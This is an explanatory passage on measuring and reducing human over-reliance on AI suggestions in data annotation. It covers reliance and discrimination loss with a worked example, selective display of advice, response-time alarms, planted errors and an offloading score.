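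Researchers have not settled on one measure of reliance. Of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, ten used the usual accept-or-reject definition and ten compared first and final answers, as Schemmer and colleagues propose. The other two used what *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) calls the technology dominance view, which expresses the influence of the advice as odds ratios.

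In routine pre-annotation, there is no first answer to compare with the final one. A project could collect first answers on a small sample of items, but answering first may make people more careful, so the sample could make their everyday reliance look better than it is.

### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong items

The annotator in the example could have done better than the AI. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to find out what went wrong. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

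reliance level = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the item, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. The loss then has two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong items. Let R be the ideal score, Rₘ the best possible score at the person's own reliance level, B the person's actual score and R₀ the better of the AI's score and the person's score alone:

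- reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)
- discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

In the example, the annotator and the AI disagree on 32 reviews. Suppose 20 of these are plainly written and 12 are ironic, and the AI is right on 17 of the plain ones but only 3 of the ironic ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the plain reviews and the annotator's first answer on the ironic ones. This gives 17 + 9 = 26 right answers. Adding the 60 reviews that both got right makes R = 86. The AI's own score gives R₀ = 80.

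The annotator followed the AI on 14 + 6 = 20 of the 32 reviews, as often as the ideal decision-maker. Reliance loss is therefore zero, but discrimination loss is (86 − 80)/6, or 100%. The annotator needs to learn that the AI is poor at irony, and being told to trust it more or less would not help.

Someone else might recognise the irony every time but follow the AI on only 15 of the plain reviews. This person would get 82.5 reviews right on average, and the whole loss of 3.5 would be reliance loss. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy might be enough to correct this loss.

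Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations did not improve accuracy in their experiment because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment's law test and found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

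The size of that loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. In the main analysis, the ideal decision-maker learns from the results which answer was right on each question. No real person could do this, so the analysis exaggerates the possible improvement. A second analysis, which grouped similar cases to avoid this problem, supported the same conclusions.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

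If people cannot tell when to follow the AI, software can try to choose which advice to show them. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk, who estimated the risk that defendants released before trial would break the terms of their release. Everyone gave an estimate first. One group then saw the algorithm's estimate only when a second program predicted that it would be more accurate than their own. The researchers had trained that program on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment.

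The table gives two scores, where 1 is perfect. The linear score is 1 minus the average error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the average squared error, which penalises large errors more.

| Advice shown | Linear score | Quadratic score | Advice followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.622 | 0.781 | 73.5% |
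| When it really was more accurate | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72.3% |

Selective advice beat constant advice on both scores, although people saw it for only 37% of defendants. In 74% of cases, the second program was right about whether to show the advice. The last row shows what a perfect program could achieve.

People also followed advice more often when they saw it less often. Within the group that saw it at random, those who happened to get less advice followed a larger share of it (correlation −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. This could be a risk if the program chose badly, because people would also be more likely to follow wrong advice.

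The algorithm alone had a quadratic score of about 0.80, higher than people with selective advice, though its linear score was lower. If estimates above 30% count as high risk, selective advice led to fewer false alarms than constant advice (23% versus 38%) but more missed violations (51% versus 42%). Constant advice might therefore be better for an annotation project where the main concern is missing a rare label.

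Selective display preserved some independent judgement. People without advice gave 10.5% of defendants a risk of zero, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. The algorithm never gave zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did. People who saw its estimates selectively gave zero 11% of the time.

Noti and Chen do not report how long people took. Since everyone answered before seeing any advice, the method would save little time in annotation beyond what people would have spent reading unhelpful suggestions. Other adaptive designs use different signals. Swaroop and colleagues used a person's record on planted errors in their follow-up study, and Srinivasan and Thomason used a person's stated trust.

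### Response time as an alarm

An annotation tool records response times anyway, so it could use them to find labels that people accepted without checking. It might send suspiciously fast acceptances to a second annotator. Doing this well would require an estimate of how long each answer should take.

Whether a response is suspiciously fast depends on the item and the annotator. An annotator who usually takes 20% less time than others should need about 8 seconds for a review that takes others 10. Accepting the suggested label for that review after 2 seconds is suspicious, but 2 seconds would be normal for a one-line review that takes others 2.5. The comparison times should come from people known to check the suggested labels, because if most annotators accept suggestions without checking them, fast answers will look normal.

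The time annotators take to catch planted errors (deliberately wrong suggestions) can show how long a real check takes. Planted errors also give a rough estimate of how often each person accepts wrong labels. If someone accepts 30% of wrong suggestions in the long run, an estimate from 20 planted errors has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The planted errors must also resemble the model's own. In the emission experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught wrong digits far more often than breaches of the task's rules, so planting only wrong digits would make annotators look far too reliable.

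A fixed minimum time is easier to set up, but a limit short enough for easy items will miss unchecked acceptance of long ones, and a longer limit will flag honest work. If the tool blocks answers until the time has passed, people can wait without reading, and fast acceptances no longer stand out, as in the census experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy.

No time limit can detect people who read the advice and are persuaded by it. Jain and colleagues found that every form of help slowed raters, including the forms that increased over-reliance. In one example from Shi and colleagues, three unaided people took 27 to 80 seconds to choose between two chatbot replies, and all picked the one the original user had preferred. Three others, who received the model's step-by-step analysis, took 57 to 347 seconds, and all picked the other reply. Shi and colleagues chose this example because the effect was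 large, but Beck and colleagues also found nearly equal times for right and wrong judgements.

Even a fairly good alarm would find few errors if the model is usually right. Suppose annotators receive 1,000 suggestions, of which 5% are wrong. They accept 100 without checking, so 5 of these labels are wrong. They check the other 900 and catch four fifths of the errors, which leaves about 9. An alarm that flags 60% of the unchecked labels and 10% of the checked ones flags 150 labels, of which about 4 are wrong. A random sample of 150 would contain about 2 wrong labels. The alarm therefore finds about twice as many errors, but a second annotator still has to review nearly 40 labels for each error found.

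Records of what people do may be more informative than time alone. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, developed such a measure for programmers who use AI tools. They record keystrokes, clicks and screenshots and divide the work into steps. A language model then estimates the steps that an average person would have needed without AI:

offloading score = (steps without AI − steps observed) / steps without AI

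Someone who completes a task in 11 steps when it would otherwise have taken 20 scores 0.45, for saving 9 of the 20 steps. In a test with 40 developers, those who had one hour averaged 0.451 and those who had four averaged 0.308, a significant difference. The one-hour group kept 15.2% of the AI-written code and the four-hour group kept 5.2%, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.072). With only 20 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the new score is the better measure.

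Padmakumar and colleagues found that developers who offloaded more generally understood their code less, but some with fairly high offloading scores understood it well because they had used the AI to learn. In annotation, a simpler record might be enough, such as whether the annotator scrolled to the end of the text or opened the source before accepting the label. Planted errors could then show whether annotators who did this caught more mistakes.
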